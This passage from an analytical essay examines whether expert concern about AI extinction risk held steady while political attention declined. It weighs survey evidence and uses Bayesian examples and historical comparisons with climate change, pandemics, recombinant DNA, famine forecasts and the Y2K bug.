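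Small changes in wording move these figures as much as a real change of opinion might. AI Impacts also asked each respondent one of several questions about extinction. In both years, the median probability of AI "causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species" was 5%. When the question specified that this would happen through "human inability to control future advanced AI systems", the median was 10%, even though the second event is a narrower version of the first and so can't be more probable. Different people answered the two questions, so no individual had to be inconsistent, but the gap shows that a difference between 5% and 10% means little unless the wording is the same.

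The choice of respondents matters even more. The organisers of a Harvard event on existential risk from AI asked their audience a slightly altered version of the broader question. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median answer of between 40% and 60% before the event, roughly ten times the researchers' figure. Most of the difference probably comes from who chose to attend, rather than from a rise in alarm between 2023 and 2026.

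Critics suspect that the AI Impacts surveys have a milder version of the same problem. Experts quoted in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* questioned who answers such surveys and how carefully. Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, replies that the invitation mentions only "the future of AI progress" and that 95% of the people who answered anything in 2023 reached the end (Grace, in *FAQ*). Only 10.3% of respondents said they had been particularly interested in the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. If all of them gave high estimates, removing them would move the median to about the 45th percentile of the full sample, where the estimate was also 5% by Grace's account.

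That accounts for an excess of committed worriers among respondents, but not for every way in which the 85% who didn't reply might differ. A constant bias also matters less for measuring change. If worried researchers are always slightly more likely to reply, each survey overstates worry by a similar amount, and the difference between surveys is still informative.

Grace also replied that respondents who had thought about the subject "a little" or "very little" gave the same median, 5%, as everyone else. This is good evidence that activists did not produce the figure, but it helps the respectability argument less than it seems to, because it also suggests that many of the estimates behind the figure didn't come from careful study. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports a survey in which 78% of AI experts agreed that technical researchers should be concerned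 about catastrophic risks, but only 21% knew the term "instrumental convergence". This is the idea, central to the usual argument for AI risk, that systems with very different goals would all have reason to seek resources and avoid being switched off. An estimate that people have barely examined can stay the same for years because they don't revise it when they learn something relevant.

### What anyone measured after 2023

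AI Impacts ran its survey again in 2024. In July 2025, AlexChalk (2025) asked for newer figures in *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?*, and Katja Grace replied that the 2024 results "should be out soon". No full account of them seems to have followed. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field from April 2026, lists no AI Impacts survey after the 2023 one.

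The 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers that Scott Alexander cites is probably the missing survey, since the year and the wording about extinction both match. If so, researchers did not become less worried during the first year of declining attention to AI safety. Over half of them put the chance of extinction or similar disempowerment at 10% or more, compared with 41% to 51% in 2023, depending on the wording. In the 2024 survey, 72% wanted safety research to get more priority, compared with 70% in 2023.

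This record runs only to the end of 2024, before Donald Trump returned to office and the Paris summit took place. No one seems to have asked a comparable sample of researchers the same extinction question since then, though several groups have asked experts about AI in other ways.

| When | Who answered | Subject | Result | Earlier round? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June–July 2024 | 4,260 AI researchers | Their single greatest worry about AI | 3% named existential risk | No |
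| 2024–25 | 475 people in the AAAI community | Whether scaling up current methods will produce AGI | 76% thought it unlikely | No |
| Late 2025 | 272 AI experts | Catastrophe from dangerous AI capabilities within five years | 21.5% chance | No |
| April–May 2026 | Experts and superforecasters | How much AI will have changed society by 2040 | More than they had expected in 2025 | Yes, summer 2025 |
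| May–June 2026 | Experts on the same panel | AI kills over 10% of humanity by 2100 | 2% if progress is slow, 10% if rapid | Not with this panel |

The 3% figure comes from O’Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, who present it as a corrective to the attention that extinction gets. They also object to AI Impacts' method because, they argue, asking scientists for the probability of a catastrophe treats them as oracles and hides how uncertain they are. That is a fair warning about the level of concern but not evidence that concern fell, because a researcher can give extinction a 5% chance and still worry most about faked videos. Misinformation was also the top concern in AI Impacts' 2023 survey, where 86% of respondents said it deserved substantial or extreme concern. O’Donovan and colleagues counted "alignment and control" separately, at 4%, so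 their 3% leaves out some people whose main worry was losing control of AI. Only about 4% of the people they invited gave usable answers.

The second row covers a survey for the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI, 2025), a scientific society. About two-thirds of the respondents were academics and a fifth were students. Their doubt about scaling concerns how AGI will come about, and perhaps how soon. Someone who doubts scaling can still think that AGI would be very dangerous once somebody found the right method. Most respondents (77%) preferred to design systems with an acceptable balance of risk and benefit rather than pursue AGI directly.

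Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, report the most alarming number, but their definition of catastrophe includes events far less severe than extinction. Either a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial losses would count, and a cyberattack might cause such losses without killing anyone. Their experts revised their answers over three rounds after seeing one another's reasons, but all three rounds took place within a single study, so the revisions don't show how opinion changed over the years.

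The Forecasting Research Institute runs the only true repeat survey, a panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public who answer new questions every month. In summer 2025 and again in spring 2026, the panel rated AI's likely effect on society by 2040 on a ten-point scale, where 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity, and 10 is comparable to the rise of humans. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares the ratings of the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. Three-quarters of the participants changed their rating by no more than one point.

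A change in who replied can't explain the rise, because the same people answered twice. The rise shows that informed people did not come to think AI was a passing fad during a year when officials were dismissing talk of AGI. But the scale doesn't measure AI risk, because a technology can transform society without escaping human control.

The panel's first answers about catastrophe depended heavily on the speed of AI progress. In Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert put the chance that AI will kill more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 at 2% if progress is slow and 10% if it is rapid. If someone who holds both figures and treats these as the only two possibilities raises their probability of rapid progress from 20% to 50%, their overall estimate rises from 3.6% to 6%, even though their views on what rapid progress would do haven't changed.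 Experts like this would become more worried when AI beat the forecasts in 2026, whatever politicians were saying.

Comparing these answers with those from an earlier forecasting tournament would not show whether anyone had become more worried, because different people answered and the tournament figures are for extinction, a much higher threshold than the death of a tenth of humanity. In those figures, which date from 2022 and which Grace and colleagues list, AI experts put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3% and superforecasters put it at 0.38%.

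### The people least likely to change their minds

By late 2025, most of the 20 safety researchers and advocates who spoke to MIT Technology Review expected dangerous AI slightly later than they had a year before, partly because of the disappointment over GPT-5. "Thank God we have more time," the researcher Jeffrey Ladish said. But according to Obsolete, they were as concerned as ever about what would happen when it came. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, thought the delay was small compared with the earlier shift, when timelines across the field had shortened from many decades to between a few years and 20. In her view, AGI at any time in the next 30 years would justify having many people work on the problem.

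These interviews are weak evidence that the danger is real, because the magazine chose people known for believing in it. Such people have built careers, friendships and reputations around the belief, and would probably keep it despite much contrary evidence. Suppose the probability that such a group would remain concerned is 0.95 if the risk is serious and 0.85 if it is not. Their continued concern would then raise a credence of 0.20 that the risk is serious only to 0.22. If most of them had recanted, it would have fallen to 0.08.

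The change in their timelines is more informative. Someone who only wanted to keep people frightened would have had no reason to admit that the threat had receded. The change suggests these people were at least paying attention to evidence about AI's progress. But they could accept that evidence without giving up their main belief, so it doesn't show that they would be equally open to evidence that AI is controllable.

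Sceptics can be just as hard to persuade. The two sides in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 project still disagreed by a factor of more than a hundred after their debate. A list of well-known sceptics who hadn't changed their minds by 2026 would therefore be no better evidence than the 20 interviews.

### Changes of mind and their reasons

People who change sides avoid much of this problem, because they have overcome whatever kept them where they were. The best-known researchers to change sides in this period became more worried, and did so near its start. When Hinton left Google in 2023, he said he had thought machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years away or more, but no longer did. Bengio also cited the unexpected abilities of ChatGPT and its successors. Both men were responding to evidence about AI, but it was mostly evidence about timing, so someone who already expected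 AI to advance quickly had less to learn from their surprise.

Some company heads moved the other way on policy. In May 2023 Sam Altman asked the US Senate to create an agency to license the most powerful models. Two years later he told senators that requiring approval before release would be disastrous for America's lead. His reason was competition, not a finding that models had become easier to control. Amodei's shift from a stark warning to an optimistic manifesto was a change of emphasis, and he has never said that the danger he warned Congress about was imaginary.

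No scientist of Hinton's standing seems to have signed the 2023 statement and later announced that the risk was not real. Critics can fairly reply that few people would, since it is much less embarrassing to stop repeating a warning than to retract it publicly. The lack of retractions is therefore evidence against a wholesale collapse of expert belief, but people who no longer mention the subject could easily have become gradually less convinced. Nobody appears to have asked the hundreds of signatories whether their views have changed.

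The International AI Safety Report also continued as politics shifted. Governments commissioned it at Bletchley, when official concern was at its height, and the first full edition came out in January 2025, just before the Paris summit. A second followed in February 2026. Saeri and colleagues describe it as cataloguing threats from biased algorithms to catastrophic loss of control. But the report reviews research rather than polling researchers, and Bengio has chaired it from the beginning, so it can't substitute for the missing surveys.

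### Fear of looking foolish

What researchers say also depends on how they expect their colleagues to react. Stuart Russell's account of senior scientists who worried privately but said nothing suggests that fear of colleagues' reactions kept people quiet before 2023. The effect could be large. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 40% of researchers believe in the risk throughout, but only 10% of those believers say so in 2021, 60% in 2023 and 30% in 2025. An outsider would hear warnings from 4% of researchers, then 24%, then 12%. Belief would seem to have grown sixfold and then halved, even though no one had changed their mind.

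Public statements probably exaggerated researchers' worry about AI risk in 2023 and understated it in 2025, because fear of speaking out can silence doubters as well as those who are worried. In the summer of 2023, a researcher who thought the extinction talk was absurd may have hesitated to contradict Hinton, Bengio and the head of their own company. Two years later, the White House was mocking "doomers", so doubters could speak freely while worried researchers had to be careful.

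Anonymous surveys reduce this pressure, which is one reason to trust the flat medians more than the list of signatories, but they may not remove it. Many researchers look down on the public's fears about AI, even though they share some of them. In 2023, 55% told AI Impacts that people's concerns about future risks from AI came to a large extent or almost entirely from misunderstandings of the research, compared with 59% in 2022. A respondent who agrees but doesn't want to seem complacent may find 5% a comfortable answer. Zero looks closed-minded when famous colleagues are sounding the alarm, and 30% looks hysterical when everyone is mocking them, but 5% seems respectable in both cases. This may explain some of the stability in the surveys.

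### What a steady expert view is worth

If researchers have not changed their minds, a minister's loss of interest adds little evidence about the risk. In the earlier three-step example, the fall in attention lowered a credence of 0.33 to 0.26. Suppose instead that, given researchers' steady opinions, the fall has a probability of 0.68 if the risk is serious and 0.70 if it is not. The credence then stays at about 0.33. The two probabilities differ slightly because ministers might know things that researchers don't, such as the results of secret tests.

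But steady expert opinion also limits how much the rise should have increased credence in AI risk. Suppose two people began 2023 with a credence of 0.20. One had read the earlier surveys and knew that the median researcher put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 5%. They learned little about informed opinion from the 2023 statement and should have stayed near 0.20. The other had assumed that researchers dismissed the danger, and had good reason to move to 0.33 after learning that they didn't. Neither should have lowered their credence much when governments lost interest, because researchers had not given ministers any new information.

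This reasoning is well supported only for 2024, and only if Alexander's figures do come from the AI Impacts survey. For 2025 and early 2026, when the political reversal was sharpest, it depends on a panel that measured AI's impact rather than its danger and on interviews with committed advocates. If AI Impacts repeated its questions and the share of researchers who put the risk at 10% or more had dropped from about half to a quarter, the person with a credence of 0.33 would have to lower it after all, and could not dismiss the drop as an effect of the election.

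## How attention to other dangers rose and fell

Hardly anyone surveyed AI researchers about extinction after 2024, so we can't tell from surveys whether informed people became less worried while governments lost interest. We can check indirectly against older dangers, because in most cases we now know whether the danger was shrinking when attention to it fell.

### Downs's issue-attention cycle

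In 1972 the economist Anthony Downs published "Up and Down with Ecology", an essay on why Americans had suddenly started worrying about pollution and how long the worry would last. He noticed that public attitudes had changed much faster than the environment had. In the long extract reproduced in Thingfinder's *Issue-attention cycle* (2018), he explains this by arguing that most domestic problems pass through five stages.

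At first conditions are bad and some experts are alarmed, but the public isn't. Then a dramatic event makes everyone notice, and people feel sure that the country can fix the problem quickly. Next they learn what a solution would require, and that the problem often comes from arrangements that benefit millions of them, as smog comes from cars. Interest then declines as some people get discouraged, some find the subject threatening and stop thinking about it, and others get bored. Finally a newer issue replaces it, and the old one gets only occasional bursts of attention.

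Downs thought most issues lose public attention while "still largely unresolved", though solving a problem would also end attention to it. He also thought conditions were usually worse before the public noticed a problem than when people became alarmed, citing racism, poverty and malnutrition. If he was right, rises and falls in attention are equally poor measures of danger.

Downs expected only some problems to go through the cycle, generally those that harm a minority (usually under 15% of the population), come from arrangements that benefit a majority or a powerful minority, and are not, or are no longer, intrinsically exciting. AI risk fits this description only in part. Many people benefit from AI, but nobody has yet suffered the harm in question, and extinction is a dramatic subject, although television news has no footage of it to show.

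Peters and Hogwood (1985) tested the theory on American federal organisations and found that government created and replaced the most organisations in a policy area when public concern was at its peak or just afterwards. Downs had noted that such bodies tend to outlive the interest that produced them, as the Office of Economic Opportunity outlived the excitement over the War on Poverty. The British and American AI institutes have also outlived the interest that produced them. Their survival is weak evidence about the danger, because public bodies often survive whether or not the original alarm was justified.

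Downs's cycle is hard to refute because he let the stages vary in length and allowed for later bursts of interest, so both the quiet of 2025 and the alarm of September 2026 fit it. The cycle is a good reason to expect attention to fall even if a danger remains, but it can't show whether a particular danger remains.

### Climate change after 2007

American concern about climate change fell sharply while the scientific case was getting stronger. In 2007 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that reviews climate research, called the evidence for warming "unequivocal" and said that human activity was "very likely" the cause, as *Partisan Polarization Widens in the U.S* recounts. Its next major assessment, in 2013, changed this to "extremely likely", raising the stated probability from at least 90% to at least 95%.

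Americans worried less about global warming between those two reports. The share who told Gallup they worried "a great deal" about it rose from 26% in 2004 to 41% in 2007, then fell to 28% by 2010, according to The Journalist's Resource's *Shifting public opinion on climate change*.

Brulle, Carmichael and Jenkins (2012), in *Shifting public opinion on climate change*, tried to explain why Americans' concern about climate change rose and fell. No polling company had asked about the threat often enough to track these changes, so they combined 74 surveys from six organisations, with 14 questions and 84,086 respondents. They used the political scientist James Stimson's method, which merges changes in the answers to many questions into a single series, to build a quarterly index of concern from 2002 to 2010. The index corresponds roughly to the percentage of Americans who saw climate change as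 a serious threat, according to an Ohio State University press release, *Political leaders play key role in how worried Americans are* (2012).

| Period | Threat index | Politics and the economy |
|---|---|---|
| 2002–2005 | About 41 to 45 | – |
| Third quarter of 2007 | About 53 (the peak) | Some leading Republicans work with Democrats on climate bills |
| End of 2008 | Below 45 | Republican opposition hardens; financial collapse |
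| Second quarter of 2009 | Brief rise | The House debates and votes on a climate bill |
| Rest of the period, to the end of 2010 | Back to the 2002–2005 level | The Senate does not take up the issue |

The researchers then examined how well five influences explained these changes: extreme weather, scientific information, media coverage, campaigning by advocacy groups, and elite cues. They measured elite cues by politicians' press statements and by votes and hearings in Congress, and they controlled for economic output, unemployment, oil prices and war deaths.

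Cues from political elites had the largest effect on public concern about climate change. Democratic statements calling for action raised concern, and Republican votes against environmental bills lowered it. *Why the Politics of Climate Change Matter* (Nettler 2012) reports that Democratic votes made no significant difference. The economy was the second most important factor. Media coverage also mattered, but it largely followed politicians' statements and the state of the economy. New papers in scientific journals had no effect, and major scientific reports had only a small one. *Partisan Battles and Shifting Public Opinion on Climate Change* (Brulle and Jenkins 2012) reports that the film *An Inconvenient Truth* raised concern strongly but briefly.

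These estimates are less certain than the number of respondents suggests, because nine years of quarterly figures provide only 36 data points and several of the influences changed together. Republican opposition, for example, hardened in the same year that the economy collapsed. Carmichael and Brulle, in *Elite cues, media coverage, and public concern*, later analysed 2001 to 2013 and again found that elite cues and the economy mattered. They also found that the weather mattered, unlike in the earlier analysis.

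In *Declining Public Concern about Climate Change* (2012), the political scientists Lyle Scruggs and Salil Benegal studied more than 30 years of opinion data and concluded that economic insecurity from the recession was the most likely cause of the fall in concern. Support for environmental policy had also weakened in earlier downturns. Data from European countries supported the same explanation, and the American Congress presumably had little influence on opinion there. Scruggs and Benegal thought that partisan conflict could not explain the suddenness or timing of the change.

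Both teams think the economy mattered and disagree mainly about how much. The timing doesn't settle the question, because Brulle and Jenkins date the start of the decline to late 2007, well before the financial collapse in the autumn of 2008, but the steepest fall came in 2008.

Following the same people over time is a better test. Researchers who interviewed 1,043 Americans in 2008 and again in 2011 found little sign that personal or local economic hardship had made people stop believing in climate change. Changes in political cues explained the drop in belief better. This favours Brulle and his colleagues, although a recession can also frighten people who keep their jobs, and American politics can't explain the European data.

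Neither team attributes the fall to reassuring discoveries about the climate. Some people thought they had such a discovery in November 2009, when someone released emails stolen from climate scientists at the University of East Anglia and critics said the emails showed scientists manipulating data. Several inquiries found no fraud. The emails also can't have caused most of the decline, because the index had dropped below 45 by the end of 2008, almost a year earlier.

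Concern about climate change later recovered, but only among some Americans. In March 2026, 44% worried a great deal, close to the record of 46% set in 2020, according to Gallup's *Climate Change Concern Near Its High Point in U.S.* Among Republicans the figure was 6%, the lowest Gallup had measured. Between 2001 and 2026, the share who attributed warming to human pollution rose from 72% to 90% among Democrats and fell from 52% to 28% among Republicans.

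One party can therefore take a danger less seriously for decades while the evidence for it grows. The split over AI among American voters is much newer, but it could last just as long, whatever researchers find.

### Pandemics before 2020

Governments' interest in pandemics used to rise with each outbreak and fade afterwards. In 2005, as bird flu spread in Asia, President George W. Bush asked Congress for $7.1 billion to prepare for a flu pandemic. The United States handed out much of its emergency stock of masks during the swine flu pandemic of 2009 and never fully replaced them. In 2018 the White House folded its pandemic team, created after the Ebola epidemic in West Africa, into another office.

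Epidemiologists stayed worried when politicians relaxed. Pundit's *Up and Down with COVID-19* quotes one in New Zealand who said he had been "preaching to empty halls" for years about the need to prepare. In September 2019, about three months before Covid-19 appeared, a board set up by the World Health Organization and the World Bank warned that a fast-moving respiratory virus could kill tens of millions of people.

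Governments did have one piece of reassuring evidence, because swine flu had turned out to be much milder than many people feared. But a mild pandemic says little about how bad the next one will be, and a quiet decade is also weak evidence about a rare danger. Suppose someone is undecided between a 1% and a 2% yearly chance of a severe pandemic. Ten years without one have a probability of 0.99¹⁰, or 0.90, at the lower rate and 0.98¹⁰, or 0.82, at the higher. The quiet decade takes their credence in the higher rate from 0.50 only to

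0.82 / (0.82 + 0.90) = 0.48.

Covid-19 made it obvious that people had been wrong to stop preparing for a pandemic. But even if it had never happened, the lapse in preparation would have been just as poor a guide to the danger, because nobody had good reason to think the danger had shrunk.

### When the fear faded for good reason

Recombinant DNA, which joins genes from different organisms, is the clearest case of attention falling because of evidence. In 1974 Paul Berg and ten other scientists publicly asked their colleagues to postpone certain experiments. They worried that gut bacteria carrying, say, genes from a tumour virus might escape from a laboratory and spread. In February 1975, scientists at a conference at Asilomar, California, agreed to resume most of the work under strict precautions. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued detailed safety rules the following year.

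Researchers also tested the danger. Volunteers swallowed the weakened strain of *E. coli* that most laboratories used, and the bacteria soon died out in their guts. In 1977 specialists in infectious disease met at Falmouth, Massachusetts, and agreed that adding foreign genes could not make this strain cause epidemics. Other scientists put the DNA of a mouse tumour virus into the bacteria and found them far less infectious to mice than the virus. The NIH began to relax its rules substantially in 1979 and relaxed them further in the early 1980s.

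Some of the people who had raised the alarm publicly changed their minds. Watson, for example, had signed the warning but was soon calling the worry foolish. Scientists do sometimes retract a famous warning within a few years when experiments count against it, which weakens the argument critics could make that signatories of the 2023 extinction statement would be too embarrassed to retract it.

Biologists also had an interest in relaxing the rules, which slowed their work, and in 1977 they lobbied hard against bills in Congress that would have tightened them. The historian Susan Wright argues in *Molecular Politics* (1994) that these politics shaped how scientists defined the danger. The Falmouth meeting, for example, concentrated on epidemics caused by one weak strain, which left out other organisms and the risks to laboratory workers. Her criticism is fair when applied to how quickly officials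 generalised from the results. But biologists wanted fewer restrictions before the experiments too, so their interest alone can't explain why so many became less worried afterwards. Decades of experiments without an epidemic have since supported their view.

The fear of mass famine is a less clear case. In *The Population Bomb* (1968), the biologist Paul Ehrlich predicted that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s. Terrible famines did occur that decade, including one in Bangladesh in 1974, but none on the scale he predicted. New varieties of wheat and rice raised harvests, and India's wheat crop roughly doubled between 1965 and 1972. The world's population growth rate had also peaked in the 1960s.

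Some of the attention had faded before any of this could refute Ehrlich. Science for the People's *Ecology for the People* (January 1973), an essay by a group of radical scientists in Berkeley, began by recalling that "not too long ago" environmental concern had been the dominant issue, largely because of Ehrlich. Seven years of his decade still remained. Poor harvests were then driving up grain prices, so people following the evidence about food should have been getting more worried. The early fall in attention looks more like boredom of the kind Downs described. Evidence explains the later de-normalization, when the forecast of imminent mass starvation lost credibility because the starvation had not come.

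Ehrlich defended the book's main argument for decades. One author's continued belief is weak evidence either way, for the same reason that the continued concern of committed AI safety advocates is. It also matters which specialists changed their minds. Ehrlich's research was on butterflies, and agricultural economists knew more than he did about how farmers respond to a shortage. Likewise, a machine learning expert may know a great deal about what a model can do and much less about how institutions would respond to it.

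People who fear a danger may also reduce it, which further complicates the famine case. Harvests improved partly because governments and foundations had worried about hunger and paid for research. But plant breeders had begun the most important work in Mexico in the 1940s, long before Ehrlich's book, so his warning can't have prompted it.

### The year-2000 bug

Many older computer programs stored years as two digits, so on 1 January 2000 they might read "00" as 1900. Experts warned of failures in banking, power and transport, and companies and governments spent hundreds of billions of dollars worldwide on repairs. When the date came, little went wrong, and planes kept flying and the power stayed on. Some errors did occur. For instance, a hospital computer in Sheffield miscalculated the risk of Down's syndrome for more than 150 pregnant women.

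Attention to the Y2K bug ended almost immediately after 1 January 2000, and rightly, since most of the remaining danger had passed. That drop in attention isn't evidence of how large the danger had been. Sceptics point out that countries such as Italy, which had done much less to prepare, also had few problems. Programmers who did the repairs reply that they found serious faults in testing, and that countries which started late could use software other people had already fixed. Both arguments have some force, and the lack of major failures at New Year doesn't settle the dispute, because both sides would have expected it once the repairs were done.

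AI risk has no such date. If advanced AI causes no disaster by 2030, people who worked on safety may say they prevented one, while sceptics may say there was nothing to prevent. The best evidence about the year-2000 bug comes from tests in which programmers set a computer's clock forward before making repairs. Testing AI models without their usual safeguards is a rough equivalent, though only existing models can be tested.

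### Marks of a fall driven by evidence

The cases differ most clearly in whether new findings came before attention fell and whether specialists changed their minds along with politicians and the public.

| Danger | Did reassuring findings come before attention fell? | Did specialists become less worried? | Had the danger shrunk, or been overestimated? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Climate change, 2007–2010 | No | No | No |
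| Pandemics before 2020 | Only a mild flu pandemic | No | No |
| Recombinant DNA | Yes | Most did | Overestimated |
| Mass famine | Not at first, but later | Many did, but not Ehrlich | Both, probably |
| Year-2000 bug | The date passed | They still dispute its size | Shrunk |

The order of events matters because people can always find a reassuring fact after they have stopped worrying. The stolen climate emails gave people a reason for losing interest after they had already lost it, but the bacteria experiments came before the NIH relaxed its rules.

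Specialists' opinions matter because specialists usually hear about new findings first. If a finding had made climate change less alarming in 2008, climate scientists should have been among the first to relax. When politicians relax and specialists don't, the politicians could still be right, but they probably aren't responding to a new finding in the field.

The fall in official attention to AI risk looks more like the climate case than the DNA one, because governments cited no finding of reduced danger and the share of researchers who gave extinction a substantial probability did not fall, at least through 2024. The resemblance is imperfect, since some people did become less worried because predicted abilities had not appeared.

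A more serious difference is that biologists could test the bacteria they feared, while nobody can yet test an AI system far more capable than people. Even if such systems would be safe, it may be impossible for now to show this decisively, so the lack of decisive reassurance is weaker evidence of danger than it would have been in the DNA debate.

How much these marks show also depends on how often attention falls because of evidence in the first place. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 80% of falls driven by evidence show both marks. Suppose also that 20% of such falls show neither, and that 90% of falls with other causes show neither. Someone who starts out thinking that half of all falls are driven by evidence, and then meets one with neither mark, should put the chance that evidence drove it at

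0.50 × 0.20 / (0.50 × 0.20 + 0.50 × 0.90) = 0.10 / 0.55 = 0.18.

If they had started at 90% instead of half, the answer would be 0.67, and evidence would still be the likelier explanation.

The five cases can't supply that starting figure. They are famous examples chosen by hand to show different patterns, so the share of them in which attention faded without good reason doesn't show how often that happens in general. Choosing famous cases also skews the sample, because people remember the warnings that everyone ignored before a disaster and forget most of the alarms that faded because the danger wasn't real. Suppose that 100 alarms fade and 10 of them concerned a serious danger. If people later remember eight of those 10 but only nine of the other 90, nearly half of the alarms they remember will have been justified, compared with a tenth of all the alarms that faded.

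An accelerationist can make the opposite mistake by listing only failed prophecies, from *The Population Bomb* to the millennium bug. To estimate how often alarms prove right, someone would need a list compiled before the outcomes were known and would have to follow every alarm on it, including the dull ones.
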